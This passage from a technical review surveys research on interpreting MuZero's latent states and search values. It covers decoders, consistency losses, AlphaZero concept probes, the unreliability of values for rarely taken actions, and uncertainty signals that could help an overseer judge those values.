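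A small latent state also has little room for information beyond the task's variables. MuZero rescales every latent vector so that its smallest element is 0 and its largest is 1. In a four-element vector, this leaves only two elements free to vary, which is also the number of variables in the task.

The researchers next traced a successful run through the latent space in two ways. First they encoded every observation in turn. Then they encoded only the first observation and applied the dynamics network with the same actions. The unrolled path went into a completely different region from the encoded one, so the model's predicted states did not match its own encodings. The same thing happened in other experiments and repetitions. The blog post reports that the predicted values along the two paths were nevertheless similar. MuZero's loss permits this mismatch between states, so a probe or decoder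 fitted to encoded states may misread unrolled ones, even if both contain the same information.

To bring the paths together, de Vries and colleagues tried adding one of two terms to the loss. With $o$ for an observation, $z_t^k$ for a latent state unrolled $k$ steps from time $t$, $h$ for the representation network and $d$ for a decoder, they are

$$\ell^{\text{contrastive}}=\sum_{k}\big\lVert h(o_{t+k})-z_t^k\big\rVert^2,\qquad \ell^{\text{decoding}}=\sum_{k}\big\lVert o_{t+k}-d(z_t^k)\big\rVert^2.$$

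The contrastive term is a consistency loss. Its gradient does not pass through the encoding of the later observations, so training moves the unrolled states towards the encoded ones. The decoding term requires each unrolled state to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. Both terms kept the unrolled and encoded paths closer together, and with the contrastive term the paths nearly matched.

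The effect of the two extra terms on performance depended on the task. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, plain MuZero solved the task in roughly 75% of cases, and neither term consistently improved performance. Performance dropped at the middle of the three weights tested. In MountainCar, both terms sped up learning, the contrastive one more so, but all versions eventually performed equally well. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the extra terms help when rewards are rare. CartPole gives frequent rewards that quickly shape the latent space, whereas MountainCar gives an informative reward only at the goal.

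They also "blindfolded" trained MountainCar agents by showing them a real observation only every so many steps, so the agents had to rely on unrolled states in between. All versions still solved the task with one observation every ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three steps. Performance fell with longer gaps, except for one agent with the contrastive term and a four-number latent state, which coped with gaps of 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode. The test used a single run per version, but it shows that plain MuZero's unrolled states can be useful for acting even when they lie far from the encoded ones, so the drift is a bigger problem for a person trying to read the states than for the agent.

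### Training MuZero with a decoder

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied larger games. They used two board games, Go on a 9×9 board and Gomoku on a 15×15 board, and three Atari games. In Gomoku, players take turns placing stones, and the first to get five in a row wins. The Atari games were Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks; Ms. Pacman, where the player avoids ghosts in a maze; and Pong, a form of table tennis.

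For each game they trained a MuZero agent together with a decoder, using the loss

$$L=L_{\text{MuZero}}+\lambda_d\sum_{k=0}^{5}\ell^{d}\big(o_{t+k},\,d(z_t^k)\big)+\lambda_c\sum_{k=1}^{5}\ell^{c}\big(z_{t+k}^0,\,z_t^k\big).$$

The middle term compares decoded observations with true ones for the encoded state ($k=0$) and five unrolled states. The last term is a consistency loss. The weights were $\lambda_d=1$ and $\lambda_c=0$ in board games. In Atari they were $\lambda_d=25$ and $\lambda_c=1$, because the images are harder to reconstruct.

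To see whether the decoder affected play, Guei and colleagues trained a second agent for each game with $\lambda_d=0$.

| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Average score | 358.9 | 383.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | Average score | 4,528.7 | 3,732.8 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.65 | 20.07 |

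The Elo ratings come from 200 games between the two versions, and the rating of 1,089 corresponds to winning 125 of them. The gap could easily come from differences between training runs, since eight Go agents with different loss weights had ratings from 919 to 1,131 with no visible trend. The results support Guei and colleagues' conclusion that the decoder doesn't affect playing strength much overall. However, the Atari agents without a decoder still had the consistency loss, so they were not ordinary MuZero agents.

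Guei and colleagues first decoded the encoded state. For positions from the end of training, the decoded boards were accurate and the outlines in the decoded Atari images mostly matched the originals, with errors such as a missing ball in Breakout or blurred ghosts in Ms. Pacman. They then gave the same trained networks positions from the beginning of training, when the agents played badly and reached situations that the final agents rarely encounter. The decoded boards now showed blurry stones where the real boards had none, and in the Atari images, bricks, ghosts and the ball in Pong were blurred or missing.

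Next, Guei and colleagues unrolled the model along the actions of recorded games and decoded the resulting latent states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed clear for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. Gomoku had some blurry, misplaced stones even without unrolling, which they attribute to its larger board. Mistakes accumulated faster in the Atari games, especially in small moving objects. Blurring affected the scores in all three games, the paddle and bricks in Breakout, the player and ghosts in Ms. Pacman, and the ball in Pong.

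Some of these Atari failures appeared before any unrolling. In the examples compared, the Breakout decoder did not show the ball, and the Ms. Pacman decoder did not clearly show any moving object. But the agent averages 359 points in Breakout, so it presumably tracks the ball somehow. Like the small vase, the ball covers too few pixels to affect the decoder's loss much, so its absence from the decoded image is weak evidence that it is absent from the latent state.

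The gap between board games and Atari also appeared over whole games. When Guei and colleagues unrolled the model from the first position to the last, the decoded board games followed the real ones closely in a PCA plot. The decoded Atari games did so only when the model started from an observation five steps earlier, which is as far as training unrolls it. Measurements on 500 recent and 500 early games per environment confirmed that errors generally grow with unrolling, grow less in board games, and are larger on the early games. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, errors levelled off after about 100 steps. Guei and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may keep errors from growing indefinitely. But errors also level off when predictions no longer track the real game, because the difference between a typical-looking frame and the true one is limited.

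Guei and colleagues attribute the gap to visual complexity, but predictability could matter just as much. In Gomoku, each action specifies where the next stone goes, and the recorded actions include the opponent's moves, so the dynamics network can produce the right board by adding one stone at a time. In Ms. Pacman, the actions cover only the player's moves, and the network has to predict how the ghosts will move. The experiments vary both factors together, so they don't show which makes latent states hard to read.

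### Inside a Gomoku search tree

A decoder can be used to inspect the nodes of MuZero's search tree. Guei and colleagues published a ten-node tree from Gomoku, showing the true board beside the decoded one. The decoder accurately reproduced the five nodes that were legal positions. The other five could not occur in a game, and their decoded boards were blurry. In one, the search had placed a stone on an occupied square, and the other four came after Black had already won.

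In one of these later nodes, White completes five in a row, which would have won the game if it had not already ended. The predicted value does not change and still favours Black, and the values at deeper nodes on the same branch favour Black even more strongly. The model has evidently carried the result of the game forward despite White's five in a row.

Such nodes are common near the end of a game, when few legal moves remain, and their share grows with the number of simulations. To test how long the values stay accurate there, Guei and colleagues took 500 recent games, unrolled the model to the end of each, and continued for another 100 steps. The values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. Training unrolls only five steps, so it can cover at most the first five of these. Within that ten-step range, the result is direct evidence for the accuracy that Schrittwieser and colleagues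 had relied on when they let the search run past the end of a game.

A person watching the search could treat a blurry board as a warning sign, but an ambiguous one, because legal positions from early training also blur. The observer also could not simply ignore the blurry nodes, because their values enter the averages that determine the move.

### Do the errors average out?

Guei and colleagues propose that MuZero plays well despite inaccurate unrolled states because its search averages many value estimates. If an action has true value $\mu$ and the $i$-th estimate is wrong by $\delta_i$, the average after $n$ estimates is

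$$\bar Q=\mu+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i.$$

Averaging the search's value estimates helps only to the extent that their errors have different signs. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and the search collects estimates of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. The errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2 cancel, and the average is 0.5. If all four estimates were 0.7, the average would be 0.7, and further estimates with the same error would not improve it.

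The researchers tested this by comparing the average value for encoded states with the average value for unrolled states over $N$ consecutive positions of a recorded game. They used $N=1$, 15 and 30. In board games these correspond to the average depth of search trees with 1, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations.

In Go, the error for single positions grew with unrolling but was much smaller for averages over 15 or 30, so overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. Gomoku showed a similar trend, and its errors settled at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference. Guei and colleagues infer that the Pong model steadily overestimates or underestimates values, within a limited range.

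Averaging cannot explain why the Pong agent still plays almost perfectly, but a steady bias may also be harmless if it is the same for every action. If the model overestimates every action by 0.2, the best action still has the highest value. The bias matters when it differs between actions. Suppose two actions have true values of 0.6 and 0.5, and the model overestimates only the second by 0.2. The second then looks better, with a value of 0.7, and more simulations would only reinforce the mistake. Pong is also an easy game, and the agent got the same score with any number of simulations.

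If averaging corrected the errors, larger search trees should not hurt performance. More simulations did improve play in Go and Gomoku, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors may eventually harm the search. They did not measure the averaged errors in Breakout or Ms. Pacman, so the direct evidence for cancellation comes from two board games whose models were already comparatively accurate.

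Even there, it covers only moves that the players made. A search also tries other moves, and Guei and colleagues cite earlier evidence from He and colleagues that MuZero evaluates unfamiliar states poorly. The search also returns to actions that look good, and an action can look good because the model overestimates its value, so the errors the search encounters are not a random sample.

Guei and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem that UCT, an older tree search rule, finds the best action as the number of simulations goes to infinity. They argue that this still holds if the average error of each action shrinks to zero, but they assume that it does, based on the measurements in Go and Gomoku. MuZero also uses a different search rule, and these agents trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move. The argument makes it plausible that search can tolerate zero-mean errors, but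 it doesn't show that MuZero's errors generally have zero mean.

### What about an ordinary MuZero?

The main limitation of the decoder study is that MuZero was trained partly on the decoder's loss. Its gradients changed the representation and dynamics networks, so the latent states had to contain what the decoder needed, even through five steps of unrolling. The clear Go boards therefore come from a MuZero trained to be decodable, and an ordinary one might store much less about the board or store it in another form.

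In Breakout, the decoded images were mostly incorrect when the weight of this loss, $\lambda_d$, was 15 or below. At 25 and above they were much better, and the consistency loss made them clearer still. In Go, the boards were clear even at a weight of 0.1, apart from some misplaced stones in a *ko*, a situation where two captures could repeat forever. A low weight puts less pressure on the latent states to be informative, but it also slows the decoder's training, so the poor Breakout images could come from uninformative latent states or from a poor decoder.

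Two agents can play equally well with different latent states, so similar scores with and without a decoder do not show that the latent states hold the same information. The scores also do not always stay the same. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that a reconstruction loss left MuZero's performance relatively unchanged, but that agents usually began to improve sooner. Popovici (2025), in *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, trained agents on about 100,000 steps of Pong, Breakout and Ms. Pacman. A reconstruction loss did not improve their scores, while a consistency loss helped in some games. The results for both were highly sensitive to the weight given to the loss.

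A cleaner method is to train the decoder while blocking its gradients from the rest of the agent, so the decoder cannot change the latent states. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, did this with a MuZero agent trained with the standard loss. They used Chaser and Climber, two games from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated level layouts. For comparison, they trained a second agent whose reconstruction loss did shape the latent states.

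The ordinary agent's encoded states precisely captured the position of the player's character, but that precision was gone five steps into a rollout. In Chaser, the agent trained with reconstruction could still predict the character's position several steps ahead. It also generally captured more fine detail, such as the positions of enemies.

This differs from the missing vase because the position of the player's own character affects reward, so an ideal value-equivalent model would need to predict it. Anand and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising and suggest that, in complex games, reward alone may be too weak a signal for learning even the parts of the dynamics that matter for the task. Performance fits this explanation. The reconstruction loss raised the average score on unseen Procgen levels from 0.50 to 0.57 (the maximum is 1), and a consistency loss raised it to 0.64. Reconstruction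 did not similarly help on new tasks in Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks.

The decoded images were compared only by eye, and in only two games. When a decoder fails, the information may be missing or just hard to extract. Still, this comparison is the closest thing to a test of what an ordinary MuZero represents in a visually complex game, and it suggests that the encoded state is considerably more readable than the rollouts.

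Experiments with a modified MuZero suggest how useful readable rollouts would be for predicting an agent's actions. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained MuZero on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They replaced its usual model with one that predicts the actual puzzle state instead of a latent state. A separate network then predicted the agent's next five actions. It got all five right 40% of the time when given only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when also given the rollout that the search had visited most often.

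Chung and colleagues also tried to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five moves. The tile had no effect on reward. For two agents without world models, access to internal activations moderately improved predictions of their actions but did not help with the tile, probably because these agents ignore it, Chung and colleagues write. A latent state that leaves out details irrelevant to reward could have the same weakness. Their MuZero avoided it because they had trained its model to predict the whole puzzle.

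### Concept probes in AlphaZero

No published work appears to have trained linear probes for human concepts on an unmodified MuZero, but research on AlphaZero provides a template for such a study. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, which had learned only by playing against itself.

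The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple example is a function that equals 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation function scores things like king safety and threats, and the researchers wrote 116 more.

AlphaZero's network had 20 main layers, each with 16,384 outputs. For every concept, at every layer and at many points during training, McGrath and colleagues fitted a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. For concepts with continuous values, the probe minimised

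$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(w^\top z_n+b-c_n\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where $z_n$ is the layer's output for position $n$, $c_n$ is the value of the concept, and $w$ and $b$ belong to the probe. The last term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer. On 30,000 new positions, a score of 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant no better than always guessing the average.

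Three baselines show what the network itself contributed: the same probes applied to the raw board, applied to an untrained network, and trained to predict random labels. For many concepts, scores were low on the raw board and the untrained network but much higher after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Scores typically rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off. In a longer version of the work, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report scores above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall evaluation from layer 10 onwards after 64,000 training steps.

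The network also represented whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so it looks at least one move ahead before any search begins. If MuZero's networks do the same, decoding every node of the search tree would miss the lookahead that happens inside the networks.

Probe scores for threats and for differences in material peaked in an early layer and dropped in later ones. The network may have used these concepts as intermediate steps and then discarded them, or encoded them in a way that a linear probe cannot read. A probe applied only to MuZero's latent state could likewise miss concepts that exist only in the inner layers of its networks. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, never had good scores. This may be partly because there are many pawns on the board, while the penalty on the probe's weights favours concepts that depend on few activations.

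The probe's errors were also informative, because they partly reflected a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was most wrong. In all 12 of these positions where the prediction was more favorable to White than Stockfish's evaluation, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for such captures, because its search can handle them, but AlphaZero's network seems to account for them already.

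McGrath and colleagues state that their probes show only correlation, not whether the network uses the concepts. A probe may even detect something that accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, added behavioural tests that check whether the agent can use a concept to win. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero's chess network that people do not already have, and extracted them as directions in the network's activations. The researchers kept the concepts that they could teach to another AI and that did not appear in human games, then turned them into puzzles. All four grandmasters who studied the puzzles improved on their earlier results.

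Researchers have since probed agents that learned to plan without an explicit model. For example, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes to read an agent's planned moves on each square of a Sokoban puzzle. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models of Atari games, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed several latent world models, but none of these models was MuZero.

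Adapting the AlphaZero method to MuZero would also require testing probes on unrolled states. Every node in AlphaZero's tree is a real position, so a probe that works on encoded positions works throughout the tree. In MuZero, a probe fitted to encoded states might not work on unrolled ones, as the diverging paths in MountainCar suggest. Fitting a second probe directly to unrolled states would show whether the information was lost or only encoded differently. This test would need a stricter baseline than the raw board, one that predicts from the root position and the actions taken since then, because in Gomoku these alone determine where every stone is.

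## How reliable are the values MuZero's model computes?

MuZero's prediction network outputs a value at every node of the search tree, so an overseer can read the values without a probe. The overseer could use them to estimate what the agent expects to gain from its chosen action, or to lose by taking a safer one. But experiments on trained agents show that the values are much less accurate for actions the agent rarely takes.

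### Errors on the agent's own policy

He et al. tested MuZero in three deterministic environments: Cart Pole, Breakout and Lunar Lander. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, and saved each agent's weights at several points during training.

Their measure of error leaves out the value network. For a state $s_t$ and a sequence of $h$ actions, it compares the discounted rewards that the environment gives with those that the model predicts:

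$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\Big|.$$

Here $r$ is a real reward and $u_t^k$ is the reward that the dynamics network predicts after $k$ steps inside the model. In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up. Suppose the pole would stay up for ten steps, but the model predicts a reward of 1 for six steps and 0 after that. With a discount of 0.997, the real rewards total 9.87 and the predicted rewards total 5.96, so the error is 3.91.

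To evaluate a whole policy, He and colleagues average the signed differences over the action sequences the policy would produce, then take the absolute value of the average. This makes the test lenient, because an overestimate on one sequence can cancel an underestimate on another.

He et al. first tested the model on the policy that should be easiest for it, the agent's own behaviour after search, which generates the training data. They looked ahead as far as training unrolls the model, which is 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Errors in the predicted values were near zero at short horizons but grew with the horizon in all three environments. They conclude that MuZero's training objective does not produce a fully value-equivalent model, since the predicted values are inaccurate even for the policy that generated the training data.

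### Errors on unlikely actions

Planning is only useful if the model can also evaluate actions the agent would not otherwise take. He and colleagues therefore computed the error in each sampled state for every possible action sequence of length 8 in Cart Pole and length 4 in the other two environments, or 256 sequences per state in each environment. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them, then averaged the errors at each rank over states and agents.

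The model's value error was larger for action sequences that were less likely under the policy. This held in all three environments and throughout training, and seemed to become clearer as training went on. He et al. suggest that this was because the policy had become more deterministic. An agent that nearly always takes the same action in a given state collects little data about the others.

Lack of data may not be the only reason, because unlikely sequences could also be harder to predict. In Lunar Lander, for example, they may end in a crash, which brings a sudden large penalty. Another experiment helps separate the two explanations. He et al. used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own point in training. If the only cause were that some policies are harder to predict, all the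 models should have been least accurate on the same ones.

Early models made large errors about later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards. When He and colleagues extended the horizon to 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the mismatch between models and policies was clearer.

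These errors limit how much planning can improve the policy, because a deeper search will not find a better policy if the model does not predict that it is better. For the same reason, an overseer who uses a partly trained agent's model to check whether a different policy would get more reward may get the wrong answer.

### How the policy prior hides model error

He and colleagues then measured how much these errors matter for planning. They compared MuZero's tree search using the learned policy prior with the same search using a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. At the leaves of the tree, they replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model, so the results depended on the learned dynamics and rewards. They limited the planning horizon to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. For comparison, they ran the same searches in the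 true environment.

| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Partial success, far below the same search in the true environment | Better than the policy prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Complete failure | Better than the policy prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Complete failure | No better than the policy prior alone |

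Even where planning with the learned model improved on the policy prior, the gain was small compared with planning in the true environment.

He and colleagues argue that the policy prior keeps the search where the model is accurate. In AlphaZero, the prior saves time by steering the search towards promising moves, and in MuZero it also steers the search towards familiar ones, because it learns to imitate the agent's past searches. A measurement in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps supports this. Compared with a search using a uniform prior, the search using the policy prior visited actions in proportions closer to the policy prior and had smaller value errors along its simulated paths.

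A result by Grill and co-workers from 2020 makes the prior's influence more precise. As *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) restates it, the search behaves as if it were choosing a distribution $y$ over actions by solving

$$\arg\max_{y}\big[\,q^\top y-\lambda_N\,D(\pi_\theta,y)\,\big],$$

where $q$ contains the estimated action values and $D$ measures how far $y$ is from the policy prior $\pi_\theta$. The weight $\lambda_N$ shrinks as the number of simulations $N$ grows. For one common search rule it is $c\sqrt{\log N/(|\mathcal{A}|+N)}$. With four actions and $c=1$, that is 0.41 after 10 simulations and 0.08 after 1,000. A larger search can therefore move further from the prior, towards actions whose values are less reliable.

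The failures in the uniform-prior experiment may be due to long rollouts as well as unfamiliar actions, because some rollouts were far longer than those in training. In Lunar Lander, the horizon was 128 steps, compared with 10 in training. Cart Pole, the only partial success, had the horizon closest to its training length. An ordinary MuZero agent avoids such long rollouts by using its value network at the leaves of its search tree.

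He and colleagues speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a richer representation of values and policies, rather than by letting it discover better plans. On this view, applying the dynamics network several times is a way to do more computation before outputting a value. The latent states along the way would then be intermediate results, and reading them as forecasts could be misleading. The experiments are compatible with this idea but do not test it. They also cover only MuZero's standard loss, and the researchers expect that reconstruction or consistency losses might help a model generalise when data are scarce.

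### How much search adds to a trained policy

The values in the search tree matter less to an overseer if the agent would have acted the same way without them. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained MuZero agents with search on eight tasks, then had them act from the policy prior alone (*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*). The last column shows the percentage of full MuZero's performance that remained, with an untrained agent's score set to 0%.

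| Task | With search | Without search | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 620 | 203 | 32.6% |
| 9×9 Go (games won against the program Pachi) | 72% | 40% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 788 | 692 | 87.7% |
| Sokoban (puzzles solved) | 97% | 85% | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92.5% |
| Cheetah (running) | 886 | 840 | 94.8% |
| Minipacman (a simplified Ms. Pacman) | 310 | 300 | 96.8% |
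| Hero (an Atari game set in a mine) | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100.3% |

The median share was 90.3%. Search contributed far more during training, where it produced better data and better policy targets. Agents trained with only one step of lookahead, and no search when acting, reached a median of 46.7%. *PriorZero* (2026), which combines a language model with MuZero-style search to play text adventures, also reports that search stabilises learning by supplying improved policy targets.

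Later work also supports the exception for Go. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its 9×9 Go agents still get stronger with more simulations at test time, although their AlphaZero-style search uses the game's real rules rather than a learned model. The values in the tree are therefore an important part of the explanation for an action in Go or Acrobot, but they explain very little in Hero, because the policy prior alone does just as well there.

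Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. With 25 to 625 simulations per move, this raised performance by a median of only about 2 percentage points over the baseline. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but there the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

Hamrick and colleagues then replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper, ignores the policy prior and picks the action with the highest value. Performance fell sharply, even with the perfect simulator. In that case the value network was the only learned component the search used, so its errors must have caused the drop. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once, but then picking the action with the highest value was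 much worse than following the policy prior. They suggest that the value network makes larger errors after actions with a low prior probability.

He and colleagues took the value network out of the search and found that the learned dynamics and rewards were unreliable for unlikely actions. Hamrick and colleagues took out the learned dynamics instead and found that the value network was also unreliable for these actions. A value that MuZero computes after an unlikely action can therefore be wrong for both reasons.

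Choosing the highest value makes such errors more harmful. Suppose five actions all have a true value of 0.5, and the network estimates 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The estimates average 0.54, but the search picks the fifth action, which the network overestimates by 0.4. Breadth-first search also passes maximum values up the tree, so errors that might have cancelled out in MuZero's own search, which averages values, do not cancel.

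The same weaknesses appeared when Hamrick and colleagues tested Minipacman agents on new mazes. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then performance dropped sharply. With the perfect simulator, performance didn't start to decline until 3,125 simulations. More search can therefore make an agent perform worse in unfamiliar situations, even when it predicts every transition correctly.

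### Why value errors persist

Training can correct a wrong value only with data from the relevant states and actions, which an agent that plans well may never collect. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *TD-M(PC)²*, using TD-MPC2, the decoder-free agent for continuous control. TD-MPC2 learns the value of its policy network's actions, but the planner, which often chooses different actions, collects the training data.

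Lin and colleagues compared the predicted values with the average return from 100 real episodes. The values were too high by 15% for a simple hopping robot and 231% for a trotting dog. On two humanoid tasks with 61-dimensional actions, they were too high by 746% and 2,159%.

Lin and colleagues use a small graph to explain why such errors last. The graph has two end states, one of which the value function overrates. A planner that looks one step ahead always finds the good end state when it starts on the left, so it never visits the overrated one and never corrects the error. The error then misleads it when it starts on the right. A greedy agent would have gone straight to the overrated state, received less reward than predicted, and corrected its estimate.

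Underestimates can also persist simply because the agent never tries actions it estimates to have low value. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used actions from a much stronger agent to evaluate a version of TD-MPC2 trained without planning. The value network greatly underestimated these actions and predicted nearly the same value for every episode.

MuZero's policy prior is trained to imitate the search, so the two should differ less than TD-MPC2's policy and planner do. But this does not make the model's values more reliable for actions that neither favours.

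Voelcker and colleagues prove that in versions of MuZero whose model samples its next latent state, the loss can also lead to wrong values even if the model is perfect. In the earlier example of a coin toss between states worth 10 and 0, the model may sample the good state when the real toss led to the bad one, and the loss then pulls the good state's value towards 0. Over many tosses, both values move towards 5. The usual deterministic model avoids this problem.

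### Can an agent flag its own uncertainty?

A value would be more useful to an overseer if it came with a warning when it was unreliable. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, obtain one without training any extra networks. They estimate the value of a state several times, unrolling the model for a different number of steps $k$ each time:

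$$\hat v^k=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i u^i+\gamma^k v(z^k).$$

If the model and the value network are both right, all the value estimates agree. Estimates of 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9 give no sign of error, but estimates of 5, 8 and 2 show that the model or the value network is wrong. Filos and colleagues measured this disagreement in Muesli, an agent with a MuZero-style model, on five Procgen games. Disagreement was always low on levels the agent had trained on. It was higher on unseen levels, but fell as the number of training levels increased.

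Agreement between value estimates does not prove that they are right. If a model predicted zero reward and zero value for every unfamiliar state, its estimates for those states would agree perfectly. Filos and colleagues left using this signal inside Monte Carlo tree search to future work.

Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built uncertainty into the search itself. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. Each predicted reward and value gets a variance, based for instance on how often the agent has visited similar states. The search passes these variances up the tree together with the values. For a path of $n$ steps, the variance of the estimate is

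$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{2j}\,\mathrm{Var}[u^j]+\gamma^{2n}\,\mathrm{Var}[v],$$

assuming that the errors along the path are independent. With two steps, a discount of 0.9, reward variances of 0 and 0.04 and a value variance of 0.25, this comes to about 0.20, or a standard deviation of 0.44.

Oren and colleagues do not assume that errors are independent between paths, because the same model produces all of them. They therefore estimate a node's uncertainty as the average of its paths' standard deviations, a cautious choice that does not rely on errors averaging out in the search tree. If four paths each have a standard deviation of 0.4, the node's is also 0.4, whereas independent errors would reduce it to 0.2.

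The search then adds $\beta$ times this uncertainty to each action's value, so a positive $\beta$ steers the search toward unfamiliar actions. Oren and colleagues tested this on Deep Sea, a grid in which only one long sequence of moves leads to the main reward. Ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero practically cannot solve it, but both could with the new search. MuZero agents that had uncertainty estimates but did not use them in the search solved the 40×40 grid in only two of five runs and never solved the 50×50 grid.

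A negative $\beta$ would make the search avoid actions with uncertain values. Oren and colleagues also propose this, but their experiments test exploration, not how well an overseer could use the uncertainty as a warning. They note that uncertainty is hard to estimate in an abstract latent space, and that uncertainty about the next state should grow as the search goes deeper, though their MuZero experiments worked without modelling this growth.

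Evidence from other planners suggests that it helps to steer planning away from actions whose outcomes the model predicts poorly. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains agents on a fixed set of recorded data and reduces rewards when the model's predictions are uncertain. In its experiments, this penalty is crucial for preventing the agent from exploiting the model's errors. In *Back on Track* (2026), a robot's planner samples candidate actions around the one its existing policy proposes, because implausible actions lead to prediction errors that the planner can exploit. MuZero's policy prior seems to provide similar protection as a side effect.

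A penalty for uncertainty lowers the value of every unfamiliar action, including safer ones that an overseer might prefer. Showing the overseer the value and its uncertainty separately would be more informative.

### Reading the value of a rare action

The search tree may contain no estimate at all for an action the agent rarely takes. In Hamrick and colleagues' implementation, the value of every action starts at 0 and changes only when the search visits it. Suppose the policy prior gives action A a probability of 99% and action B 1%, and A's average value stays at 0.5 on the rescaled range from 0 to 1. After 799 visits to A, MuZero's selection formula gives A a score of 0.55 and B a score of 0.36, so the search uses its 800th simulation on A as well. An overseer who then looked up B's value would find the initial 0, which isn't evidence that B is bad. During training, random noise added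 to the prior at the root gives such actions a better chance of a visit.

The overseer could get an actual estimate of B's value by applying the dynamics network to B and reading the value of the resulting latent state. But He et al. and Hamrick et al. found this kind of estimate the least reliable. The estimate for the agent's usual action is more reliable, at least over a few steps. A claim that the agent chose A because B was worse depends on both estimates, so it is only as reliable as the one for B.

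Even a small error in the computed values can reverse the order of two actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, although a relaxed definition allows a "safe horizon" within which planning avoids exploitation.

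Ranking can be hard even when the agent might plausibly take any of the options. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) studied models that predict future images along with actions, and sampled 16 candidate action sequences in each of 64 situations. Choosing by learned value succeeded in 51.6% of cases, compared with 50.2% for choosing at random, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing with knowledge of the real outcomes would have succeeded in 59.4%.

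The difference between two values is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if someone made the agent act differently. An overseer who wants to know how much reward the agent would lose by taking a rare but safer action would do better to try the action in a trusted simulator, or in the real environment if that is safe, and compare the rewards with the model's prediction. Adding the results to the training data would also give the model some of the experience it lacks.

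## What can probes recover from Dreamer and similar models?

Dreamer's latent states should reveal more than MuZero's about what an agent expects to happen, because most versions of Dreamer are trained to reconstruct their observations. Researchers have used probes to recover object positions and the layouts of small mazes from Dreamer and similar models, but have had much less success with rotations and large mazes. Probe scores are also a poor guide to how well an agent plans, since models with nearly equal scores can perform very differently.

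### What a decoded image leaves out

Unlike MuZero, Dreamer has an image decoder, but a decoded image contains only what the camera would show. In a first-person maze, the image leaves out the room behind the agent, even if the latent state contains a full map. A single frame also doesn't show how fast an object is moving.

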